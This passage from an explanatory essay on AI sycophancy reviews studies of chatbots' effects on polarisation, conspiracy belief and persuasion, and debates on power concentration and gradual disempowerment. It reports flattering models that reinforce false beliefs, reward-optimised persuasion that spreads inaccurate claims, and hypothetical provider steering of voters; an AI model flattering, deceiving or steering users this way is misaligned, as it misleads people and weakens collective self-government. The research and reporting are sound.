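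The researchers measured polarisation as the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. They divided every choice by its standard deviation so they could combine different tasks.

| | Standard chatbot | More flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of its arguments that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
| Change in the gap, compared with no chat | −0.22 standard deviations | −0.03 (no clear change) |

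Without a chat the gap was 1.03 standard deviations, so the standard chatbot narrowed it by about a fifth, even though it flattered people and mostly supplied arguments on their side. The researchers attribute this to neglected counterarguments, one of which can matter more than several familiar points in favour. In tasks with a correct answer, people also made smaller errors after talking to the standard chatbot. A more flattering chatbot neither narrowed nor widened the gap.

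Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% wrongly expected the chatbot to push people apart. The experiment also offers some reassurance that the market may not make chatbots more sycophantic. Participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, and Conlon and Schwardmann saw no clear trend towards more sycophancy among 54 other models. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred flattery, but the alternative was disagreement. Users may want a chatbot that is on their side without wanting one that flatters them more than current models do.

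The 0.22 cannot be applied directly to elections. Few of the 30 tasks were political, and none depended on party loyalty. Deciding about abortion also differs from deciding how much to save, because people have usually heard the other side's arguments about abortion and rejected them. Participants could earn a bonus for engaging seriously with the chatbot. They used it for only three minutes, so the 0.22 does not measure the effect of years of use.

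*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports a less favourable result for standard chatbots, from a laboratory puzzle in which people tried to discover the rule behind sequences of numbers. An unmodified GPT model behaved much like one told to supply only examples that fitted the user's guess, and the people who used it became about 5 points more confident. Others saw random examples that obeyed the true rule, some of which contradicted their guess. It is uncertain how this applies to politics, but the experiment shows how someone could become more confident in a wrong idea without being told anything false, because every example they see fits it.

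Confidence in political views might also grow slowly. Nobody has yet followed people through months of political conversation with flattering and neutral chatbots. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues found no increase in certainty, but it covered personal matters.

### Conversations that correct people

Chatbots can also change minds by disagreeing. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 people who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which responded to each person's reasons with evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the effect lasted at least two months. The conversations also weakened belief in conspiracies that the participants had not discussed.

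A 20% fall would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so the typical participant became less sure but probably still leaned towards believing. Even so, that is a large change for one conversation on a topic where many people had assumed evidence was useless.

Later work supports the main finding and helps explain it. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the effect persists when people think the AI is a human. A separate team, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, found that a chatbot also reduced belief in conspiracy theories about health, and concluded that it succeeded even though people knew it was an AI. *Just the Facts* (2026) examined the chatbots' messages and linked larger reductions in belief to factual argument. Rapport, storytelling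 and appeals to empathy did not explain the success.

This agrees with the third experiment by Rathje and colleagues, in which facts also changed attitudes and validation did not. Facts seem to account for most of the change in both directions, so the outcome depends on whether the chatbot selects facts against the user's belief, as a debunking chatbot does, or facts that support it, as a flattering one does.

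The main weakness of the debunking experiments as evidence about ordinary use is that the researchers chose the chatbot's task. At home, someone who believes the Moon landing was faked can ask for evidence that it was, and close the window if the answer is annoying. Users in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues mostly preferred chatbots that agreed with them. The debunking experiments show that a chatbot can correct people who are willing to listen to it, but not how many people would choose a chatbot that corrects them.

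Agreement can also reduce hostility if it comes from an unexpected side. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a two-wave experiment, begun in September 2025, in which American partisans discussed an issue they cared about with a chatbot that represented one of the parties. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations, either by disagreeing as a member of the participant's own party or by agreeing as a member of the other. A Republican who finds that a Democrat shares her view on housing learns something about Democrats that she would not learn from an ordinary assistant agreeing with her, because the assistant does not represent any group.

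*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) also found that the effects of political dialogue on participants' attitudes to the other side depended on how the dialogue was set up. The researchers asked 527 Republicans and Democrats to argue for or against their own position, with or without an AI's help.

### AI as a mediator

In all these experiments, each person talked to a chatbot alone. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested AI as a mediator between people. Members of small groups in the United Kingdom each wrote down their opinion on a political question. The AI drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members criticised the leading draft, and the AI revised it. Across experiments with 5,734 participants, people chose the AI's statements over those of human mediators about 56% of the time. They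 also rated the AI's statements as clearer and less biased, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

This system was also optimised for approval. It predicted how much each member would like every draft and selected one that scored well across the group. A draft that delighted Ruth and insulted her neighbour would have scored badly. The best statements gave weight to the minority's objections while respecting the majority view. Optimising for approval can therefore produce fair statements when people who disagree have to approve of the same text. An ordinary chatbot needs to satisfy only one person at a time, so its answer to Ruth is not marked down for insulting her neighbour.

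Agreement doesn't prove that a decision is good. A group can agree on a statement because it is vague, or because everyone is wrong about the river. The experiment shows that AI can help people find words they all accept. That can help a council learn what residents have in common, but the council would still need an engineer to assess the river.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues recommend a simpler design for public consultations. Participants vote on short statements, and software identifies groups with similar opinions and promotes statements that appeal across them. Because participants don't submit essays, a flood of AI-written letters has less effect, provided the system can confirm that each voter is a real person.

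### Evidence from real elections and institutions

No published study has shown that flattering chatbots changed a real election result or a real institution's decision. The audits measured chatbots' answers, and the experiments measured attitudes or choices, mostly soon after a conversation. Egorov and Sonin's results are mathematical. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that the dynamics they describe are already visible, but in one of their clearest examples of an overwhelmed institution, activists did not need AI. After the 2020 election, they sent so many public records requests that places such as Maricopa County, Arizona, had to divert substantial staff time from running elections.

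The lack of evidence only weakly suggests that there is no effect, because nobody can rerun an election without chatbots, and flattery that confirmed both sides equally might leave the result unchanged. Any effect would then show in how people treated the result, whether they still talked to opponents, and whether either side admitted mistakes.

Researchers could get better evidence from an experiment. Before a referendum like the one on Ruth's flood barrier, they could randomly assign several thousand regular chatbot users to a flattering assistant, a neutral one or none for three months. They could then compare what people know about the agreed facts, how often they discuss the question with someone who disagrees, what they write to the council and whether public records show that they voted. After the vote, they could give everyone the engineer's report and see who changes their mind.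 The experiment would not show whether chatbots had changed the outcome, but it would test most of the steps by which a flattering answer could lead to a bad collective decision.

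## How it could concentrate power

The last step of the argument is that those who control AI systems, or the systems themselves, could gain power in three ways. A provider could win people's trust by pleasing them and later use that trust to steer them. People could gradually lose influence, without anybody planning it, as institutions come to need them less. Or leaders could rely on systems that flatter them while contented citizens stop resisting. Experiments have tested part of the claim about steering, but the other two claims rest mostly on reasoning and historical comparison.

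### Steering people who trust the system

Suppose Ruth's town votes next year on a tax on data centres, and the company that makes the town's most popular chatbot is building a data centre nearby. To defeat the tax through the chatbot, the company would have to change the chatbot's answers, sway enough voters, make the effect last until polling day and avoid detection.

Researchers know most about the use of AI to persuade voters. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position before and after talking to a model that argued for it. When the researchers told the models to concentrate on facts and evidence, opinions moved by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had no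 persuasive conversation. When they told the models only to be persuasive, the shift was 8.3 points. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42% of the original effect.

The experiments also indicate who could acquire this ability. Larger models were more persuasive, but a tenfold increase in computing power added only about 1.6 points. By comparison, two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Tailoring arguments to each person added less than half a point on average.

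The researchers also trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn they generated at least 12 replies and used the highest-scoring one, much as Shapira and colleagues did in their test of sycophancy. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger version of GPT-4o. So AI providers are not the only ones who can make AI persuasive. But across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

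*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. The whole project covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion on ten British policy proposals, relative to a non-political chat, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
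|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours, with practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

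The debaters had chosen the issues themselves and could win up to £1,000. Even so, the AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers slowed it to the debaters' pace, roughly 50 words every 90 seconds. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed, compared with 12 when slowed. Its advantage seems to come mostly from how much information it can supply.

False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. People's sense that their conversation partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). Users' own judgment is therefore a weak safeguard against a provider that wants to mislead them.

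The AI could also change what people did. In a fourth study, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either Claude Opus 4.6 or a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable. A company that wanted to defeat the tax would do better to start shortly before the vote or repeat its message.

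### What flattery would add

None of these experiments measured trust built by flattery. In the 2026 studies, participants talked to a stranger without knowing whether it was a person or an AI. The experiment by Rathje and colleagues that separated facts from validation suggests that flattery adds little to an argument's persuasiveness.

Flattery might matter more for keeping an audience than for persuading it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that mass persuasion often depends more on how many people see a message than on how persuasive each message is. Their participants were paid and talked for a median of 14 minutes, but few voters would talk to a campaign for that long. People already return to popular chatbots by choice. If pleasing users keeps them coming back, approval optimisation could give a provider the repeated conversations that a campaign would struggle to get.

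Trust could also make the message more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues note that text messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective. A chatbot that someone has confided in for three years may have some of that advantage, but this is conjecture. Researchers could test it by giving one group a flattering assistant and another a neutral one for three months, then having both assistants make the same case on a new issue. Any extra shift in opinion in the first group would come from the relationship.

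A small effect could decide a close vote. Suppose 30% of the town's voters discuss the tax with the chatbot, and its altered answers turn 3% of them from yes to no. That is 0.9% of all the voters, enough to change the gap between the two sides by 1.8 percentage points. This would reverse a result of 50.5% to 49.5% for the tax, but not one of 55% to 45%. The 3% is invented, because the experiments measured agreement on a scale, not votes.

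### Would anyone notice?

A chatbot's political behaviour can be changed centrally. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and against company policy, to make it give a particular answer on a political topic.

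According to xAI, one person did this and the company did not plan it, so it shows what someone with access can do but not what providers intend. It also failed to steer users, because the answers were so out of place that they noticed almost at once. But if a chatbot left out just one of the three best arguments for a data centre tax, its answers would look ordinary.

A government could also pressure a provider through regulation, contracts or threats. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues observe that developers already revise their models' rules in response to political pressure and legal requirements. Much of this revision is legitimate, as when a law forbids helping with fraud. A demand to play down criticism of a minister would be steering, but the two kinds of change can be hard for outsiders to tell apart, especially if the provider does not publish its reasons.

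An AI provider can steer public opinion without deceiving users. Hackenburg and colleagues describe a contest in which both sides have equal access to the best AI. The provider could still favor one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for. If the model writes excellent leaflets against a tax but declines to write any for it, a provider that opposes the tax gains an advantage without having won anyone's trust.

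The same technology could spread power instead. Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help a small charity that can't afford canvassers compete with a rich one. This depends on people being able to use another provider's model. A provider that refuses to argue for the tax has little power if a rival's model will do it equally well, and the results for the small open model suggest that such a rival will often exist. But voters who only ever ask one chatbot can still be misled by what it leaves out.

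### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence even if no company or machine set out to take it. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But economies, states and cultures have also always needed people to work, think and cooperate, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more. If AI takes over much of that work, institutions will be able to neglect people with less harm to themselves.

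A government that lives on taxes from wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. Governments that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. Kulveit and colleagues expect that relying on taxes from AI profits would have a similar effect. AI could also replace soldiers and police officers, who might refuse an order. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws meant.

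User approval plays no part in Kulveit and colleagues' account of the state, since an efficient but rude AI would weaken citizens' bargaining position just as much. It matters more in their account of culture, in which ideas and customs compete to spread, some by helping people and others by exploiting human weaknesses. Harmful ideas used to be limited because a community that adopted a ruinous ideology tended to fail, and the ideology failed with it. That limit weakens if AI systems can create and pass on ideas themselves.

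AI also speeds up the process. It can test many versions of a story to find the one people respond to most, and it can offer affection and patience that people often lack. Kulveit and colleagues fear that appealing but harmful ideas will spread before societies learn to resist them, the way they slowly learned to recognise spam.

Changes in one area could reinforce changes in another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could spend the money on lobbying and on improving AI's public image. If the state then supports people who have lost their wages, those people would depend on the state more and have less leverage over it. Kulveit and colleagues support these forecasts with history and economic reasoning, and they propose measures that could test them, such as the share of widely consumed content that humans create.

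People can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. If flattery left Ruth's town too divided to agree on any plan for the river, the town would lose control in this sense, and with it collective self-government. But power would not become concentrated, because no company would control the river instead.

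### The critics of gradual disempowerment

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes that its author describes as very rough, accepts some of this but doubts that everyone would lose power. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people, so the author expects power to concentrate among owners, executives and officials. The author thinks a world in which all humans lose power even though AI does what its developers intend is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

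Kulveit and colleagues mainly fear that humanity as a whole will lose influence. The critic thinks it more likely that a small group will keep its influence while most people lose theirs, which is hardly reassuring about the concentration of power.

The two sides also disagree about culture. The critic argues that people with money will still decide what sells, and that those whom AI exploits will visibly do badly and lose status, while others will copy the people who flourish. In the comments, members of Kulveit's team replied that culture shapes people's preferences, so whoever dominates its production also influences demand. They cited anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have little money but, they claim, influence right-wing debate in the United States, including Elon Musk's opinions. The critic answered that people would still own the AI systems that produce culture.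 The team responded that owners already publish clickbait because it pays.

The critic's point about copying successful people is strongest when the harm is easy to see. Most people can tell that a neighbour who spends all day on his phone is not doing well. But Elena's editor was delighted with her, and Ruth says she has never been happier, so people looking for someone to copy might well choose one of them.

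The critic asked how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could lose power if they had truthful AI advisers, since they would see the danger coming and could agree to prevent it. Kulveit's team answered that formal power can become empty, as it has for the British King, who has little say in many of the things the government does in his name. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was beheaded, and later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew that. If that history is a guide, a transfer of power to AI would involve open conflict, which people could at least recognise.

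The team also argued that leaders might see the danger and accept it anyway. A leader could choose to be rich and powerful for a century and let AI take over afterwards. If enough rivals made that choice, others would have to follow or fall behind.

The critic suggests waiting, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider a similar argument, that societies have always adapted to new technology, and reply that AI may weaken the institutions societies would rely on to adapt. That risk is a reason to start measuring early, but it does not show that the response would come too late. The effects measured so far are small, so there still seems to be time to study them.

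### Flattered leaders and contented citizens

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also tries to argue the side it criticizes, using a scenario centered on flattery. Developers know how to build truthful AI but stop offering it because customers prefer systems that flatter them and their political faction. Governments want systems that justify their actions. Eventually the companies come to believe their own assurances, and even their staff have no adviser that will warn them of a catastrophe.

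The critic found this scenario more convincing than expected, but still unlikely. AI has to be truthful where people can check its answers, and that truthfulness might carry over to other questions. Companies could also keep truthful models for internal use. Both the scenario and the critic's reply are conjecture.

Human advisers provide a partial precedent for AI systems selected for user approval. In a 1993 paper on "yes men," the economist Canice Prendergast used a mathematical model to show that employees whose pay depends on a manager's opinion of their work have a reason to report what they think the manager already believes. Such AI systems have a similar incentive. One of Kulveit's defenders also asked why political leaders so often choose bad advisers today. Some leaders may have access to good advice but not want it.

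AI could make the problem worse by making talented flatterers easy to find. A commenter on the notes pointed out that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire despite his hostile opinions because few writers on its own side were as witty. With AI, anyone can have clever company that agrees with them. The commenter found this encouraging, since people who prefer content that defends human interests would always be able to find it. It is less encouraging in the case of rulers, who would no longer have to turn to able critics for the best company.

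Replacing several advisers with one system could also remove useful disagreement. Suppose each of a mayor's five advisers has a 30% chance of objecting to a bad plan, independently of the others. The chance that at least one objects is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If she instead asks only a chatbot that is as likely to object as any one adviser, the chance falls to 30%. Keeping the five advisers might not help much if they all consult the same chatbot first.

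The mayor doesn't gain power from going uncorrected, though. She will make more mistakes and may lose the next election because of them. The danger to self-government grows if citizens are too contented to punish those mistakes, but there is little reason to think that flattering chatbots make people contented. Such a chatbot pleases its user rather than the mayor, so if he is furious about the flooding, it may well tell him he is right to be. OpenAI itself described its April 2025 update as fuelling anger. The protests over GPT-4o also showed that people who are fond of a chatbot can organise within hours, although they did so to defend the product.

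A government that ran a popular chatbot, or controlled the company that did, could use it to both please and steer people. Kulveit and colleagues note that oil-rich states can keep the loyalty of important groups by distributing money. But a government might not need to keep people content. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI surveillance to help states predict and stop protests, and that would work even if citizens were unhappy.

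### Whether dividing power would help

Writers who share these worries disagree about whether soft control is concentrated in one place. In an essay, Cosmos Institute accepts that it matters who owns the models and how governments regulate them, but considers these the wrong questions to start from. They follow from the approach of Montesquieu, the eighteenth-century thinker who wanted to divide power so that each part would check the others. The institute argues that soft despotism never gathers in one place, so there is nothing to divide. It proposes building tools that leave people more capable, because laws can't restore a habit of self-government that people have lost.

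Suppose a court splits the company behind the town's chatbot into five, and each new company chooses its model based on user approval. Ruth can then choose among five agreeable advisers, but that choice doesn't improve her judgment. She may be worse off if the companies compete for her by flattering her more. This example supports the essay's argument.

The split does little about comforting answers, but it makes steering voters harder for the company that wants to defeat the tax. If the company keeps a fifth of the users, it reaches 6% of voters instead of 30%, and the same 3% effect changes the gap between the two sides by less than 0.4 points. Anyone suspicious can also compare its answers with those of four rivals.

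Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues think AI could concentrate power in the few companies and states that control advanced models and computing power, as institutions come to depend on them. They draw on sociologist Michael Mann, who distinguished economic, ideological, military and political sources of power. In the past, citizens who lost ground in one area could often push back in another, for example by threatening unrest when the rich had captured politics. AI could weaken citizens in all four areas at once. Parts of this are still some way off. For instance, their draft describes autonomous weapons as still largely in development.

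Cosmos Institute can reply that citizens who have lost the habit of judging for themselves will not use any leverage a law gives them. This is a good reply, and it explains why breaking up a company would not be enough. But the claim that soft control has no centre fits the public opinion of Tocqueville's day better than it fits chatbots, because a single company changed how GPT-4o treated hundreds of millions of people over one weekend.

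The essay's remedy also leaves power with whoever builds the tools, since the builder has to decide which kinds of difficulty will strengthen a user. One reader asked in a comment whether large companies would add such difficulty, given that convenience drives their growth. Tocqueville's townships gave people real decisions to make. A chatbot that asked Ruth harder questions might improve her judgment, but she would still have no say in how the company ran it.

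### Who decides if users do not

Some people would rather leave the decision to users. If a tenant's AI argues her case as well as her landlord's lawyer argues his, she has more power than she had before. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that giving each person an AI to represent their political interests could fix many problems of oversight. A provider that overrides what users like has to substitute some other judgment, usually its own.

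Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call a version of this danger *normative centralisation*. A government that buys a model also gets the developer's written rules about which topics are acceptable and which requests to refuse. If a ministry uses the model to prepare advice on family law, the developer's assumptions about families may influence the advice, though no voter chose them. This can happen even when the model works as intended. It is also harder to notice than losing access to computer chips, which a state would recognise as pressure.

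Buyers have some protection because they can often adjust a model's instructions, and a group of countries could adapt an open model to its own values. But the group would still depend on a few suppliers for chips and would have to decide whose values to use. Many governments also lack the expertise to question or change a model's defaults, so the defaults will matter most in those countries.

The same concern applies to individual users. Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot whether to end a tiring friendship, and the provider's rules make it urge reconciliation. That may be good advice, but if the chatbot gives it to millions of people, a few employees' view of friendship has more influence than any columnist's ever did.

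Developers who optimise a model for user approval still make the decisions, even if they say they only give people what they want, because they choose which of those wants to measure. OpenAI, for example, chose to count thumbs-up clicks in GPT-4o's training and chose how much weight to give them.

Seeking a user's approval can also conflict with following her instructions. If Ruth tells her chatbot to argue with her, and it is trained on her clicks, it may soften its objections because she rewards the gentler ones. Following her instruction would mean accepting a lower rating. In such cases, putting the instruction ahead of approval gives power back to the user, and the provider can do this without deciding what a good life is.

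This does not help with a user who has thought about it and still asks for flattery. The provider must then either comply or override her judgment. The earlier objection to paternalism is a reason to comply when the flattery could harm only her. The right choice is less clear when she is deciding how to vote or planning a quarrel that affects other people, and a provider that refuses her request to protect them is making a political decision.

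The public could make some of these decisions instead. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues cite work in which representative samples of people discussed and wrote the rules for a model. Models with these rules did about as well on safety measures as models with developers' rules, and showed less bias. In 2024, Taiwan randomly selected 447 citizens to discuss deepfake advertisements in 44 online rooms, and an AI system combined their proposals the same day. Taiwan then passed a law with support from several parties, and advertisements impersonating public figures fell by 94% within a year.

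People disagree more about friendship and religion than about fraud, so rules for a chatbot's advice are harder to agree on than rules against fake advertisements. A national assembly could impose the majority's values on everyone else, which is why Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues want communities to be able to write their own rules. The chatbot's provider would still have to implement the rules, and the assembly would have to take the provider's word that the chatbot follows them unless outsiders can inspect the training and test the result.

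## Changing the target: training, product design and law

The argument depends on all five steps, so a remedy only has to prevent one. Developers can change what they train models for, which would prevent the first or second step. Designers can build products that make users exercise their judgment, which addresses the third. Laws can forbid certain results whatever caused them, but most current rules protect individuals and barely address the last two steps.

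### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues would leave the preference data alone and subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer endorses a user's false belief:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ × A(x, y)

As before, A is 1 for an answer that endorses the belief and 0 for one that does not. The number λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement on a prompt is

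λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers. If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already favours correction and the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among models that agree no more often than the base model, the one trained with this penalty stays closest to what ordinary training would have produced.

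In the Great Wall example, the agreeing answer had a reward 0.20 higher than the correction. With β = 0.1, the penalty is also 0.20, which cancels the gap, and the model still agrees half the time, down from 88%. The penalty has to be larger when a few agreeing answers earn very high rewards. In the earlier case where 1% of agreeing answers got a reward of 1, it is about 0.44, even though corrections had the higher average reward.

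This correction doesn't remove the sycophancy a model had before reinforcement learning, so a model that starts at 50% agreement stays there. A larger penalty would push agreement lower, but the model would also depart further from what the raters preferred.

The penalty also works only if developers can tell when a user is wrong. If their software mistakenly flags a user who is right, on a question where the reward favours neither answer, the same penalty of 0.20 would cut agreement from 50% to about 12%. The model would then usually contradict that user. Detecting agreement is difficult too, because users often only imply their beliefs and a soft endorsement can look neutral. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

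Shapira and colleagues have not tested their version in training. They cite 2024 work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score when choosing the best of several answers. It is not yet known whether the smallest possible correction preserves more of the benefits of preference training. The method offers little in the case of the man who missed his father's birthday dinner, since nobody can reliably label him as wrong.

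### Rating advice after its consequences

People who rate advice immediately have to guess how it will turn out, and the advice itself influences their guess. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to remove that influence through hindsight simulation, which means showing evaluators a simulated outcome before they rate the advice.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and a shop's listing doesn't give the resolution of one model. Buying a suitable set is worth 1 to her, an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. The set has a 20% chance of being suitable. If a chatbot admits that it doesn't know the resolution, she buys nothing and gets 0. If it assures her that the set is 8K, she becomes 90% confident, expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and gives the chatbot a good rating. But the purchase is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the honest answer is rewarded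 over the false assurance only if she rates the chatbot after delivery.

In the training set-up, a language model plays the shopper and decides what to buy. A "world model", which can be another language model, then simulates what happens next. An evaluator compares two conversations only after this simulation. If the world model isn't given the chatbot's messages, the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by making false promises. An inaccurate simulation could still train the chatbot to give bad advice, but it would not add an incentive to deceive.

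Liang and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, Llama-3-8B, one on immediate ratings and one on ratings made with hindsight. They then had 200 people use the models in ten shopping scenarios. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether anything they had bought met their requirements, and then rated the chatbot again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
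| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared these two models by on-the-spot ratings would have seen almost no difference between them. That is a strong reason not to rely on such ratings to choose which version to release.

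The improvement in sycophancy was much smaller. On a general test where lower scores are better, the model trained with hindsight scored 0.667, the one trained on immediate ratings 0.700, and the original model 0.685. The small improvement is unsurprising, since the training consisted only of shopping conversations.

Shopping also suits the method unusually well because whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact. Judging advice about the birthday dinner in a simulation would require guessing how the father felt. A provider could ask real users a month later, but it would have to connect their private conversations with what happened in their lives, which would considerably reduce their privacy.

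Even real hindsight would miss some harms. Delayed feedback should catch messages that users regret sending, but not false beliefs that they never recognise as false, like those in the study by Sharma and colleagues. And if an assistant has taught a writer to love praise, she will still rate the assistant highly a year later. Delayed feedback corrects mistaken predictions about what will satisfy users, but it doesn't show whether the system changed what satisfies them.

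### Written principles

Developers can also give user approval less weight by writing down how a model should behave and training it on answers graded against that text. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to push back politely on requests that run counter to the user's best interests. OpenAI has said the aim is to "empower users to make their own best decisions", which includes giving critical feedback when appropriate. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) rejects revenue and "non-beneficial time-on-site" as goals for the model. Someone must still decide which time spent with a chatbot is beneficial.

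*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's equivalent, covers the same matters at greater length. It says Claude should avoid "empty validation" and be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection", as when someone wants a piece of code but doesn't want to learn programming. If a user relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

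The test for reliance resembles Frankfurt's and Dworkin's accounts of autonomy, and has the same difficulty with Ruth, because she endorses her reliance. Another of the constitution's tests would serve her better. Under it, influence is suspect if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing it, or if the person would be upset to learn of it. This is close to Christman's question of whether she would disown her choices if she saw how she came to make them.

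Askell and colleagues also want Claude to favour "independent thinking over reliance on Claude", partly because Claude could make people's views more alike by nudging so many of them towards its own. They count damage to collective self-government as a harm, and want Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately.

A well-worded specification does not guarantee good behaviour. According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the February 2025 version already contained the rule "Don't be sycophantic". OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o two months later. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may not always live up to their constitution, and according to a commentary in Lawfare, the constitution's importance depends partly on how much it changes the model's behaviour. The grading can also go wrong if the criteria reward agreement,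 as in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

For users, the main drawback is that a model following its developer's principles may lecture them or refuse their requests. Askell and colleagues try to limit this by warning against moralising and by letting users ask for harsh feedback. The developer can still rewrite the principles at any time, so this remedy doesn't reduce the power it has from setting the standard.

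### Has sycophancy fallen?

Developers report that their newer models flatter people less. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% on prompts designed to provoke them. Such a test can measure how well a model resists prompts known to elicit flattery, but not how often ordinary users encounter it.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer to measuring that. From a sample of conversations in March and April 2026, the company picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An AI grader looked for signs of sycophancy, such as excessive praise or giving way when challenged, and found it in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude's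 answer and 9% when they did not.

These rates aren't comparable with the 51% that Cheng and colleagues found for Reddit posts, because the questions and the definition of sycophancy differed. But the rates do suggest that the remaining problem lies in relationship advice, which usually relies on one person's account of a quarrel, and where people tend to argue when they don't like the answer.

Anthropic used this finding in training. It created relationship scenarios that reproduced the ways users push back, had the model write two responses to each, and had another copy of Claude grade them against the constitution. In relationship guidance, the resulting Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. It also improved on other topics, which suggests that the training generalized.

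To compare the models, Anthropic took real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had flattered someone, gave the new model the first part of each as if it had written Claude's replies, and graded what it wrote next. This is a demanding test, because models tend to stay consistent with what they appear to have said. But the choice of conversations may exaggerate the improvement. If some of them came from Opus 4.6, they were ones in which that model had flattered someone, so a successor that flattered people in different situations would look better even if it did so just as often overall.

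Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the fall, since much else changed between the two models. It used one of its own models for the grading, and the conversations it compared came only from people who had clicked the feedback button. Outside evidence is weaker. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear upward trend when they compared models, which is compatible with a fall but doesn't establish one.

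A lower average could also hide the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced, where a model harmed only the few users who rewarded it. Outsiders would need much more than a published percentage to detect this. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy* (2025) lists questions that companies could answer, such as whether they have compared how flattering and blunt versions affect retention, whether executives' pay depends on daily messages, and which independent evaluators can test a model before its release. The answers would also help settle the first step of the argument.

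### Products that ask more of the user

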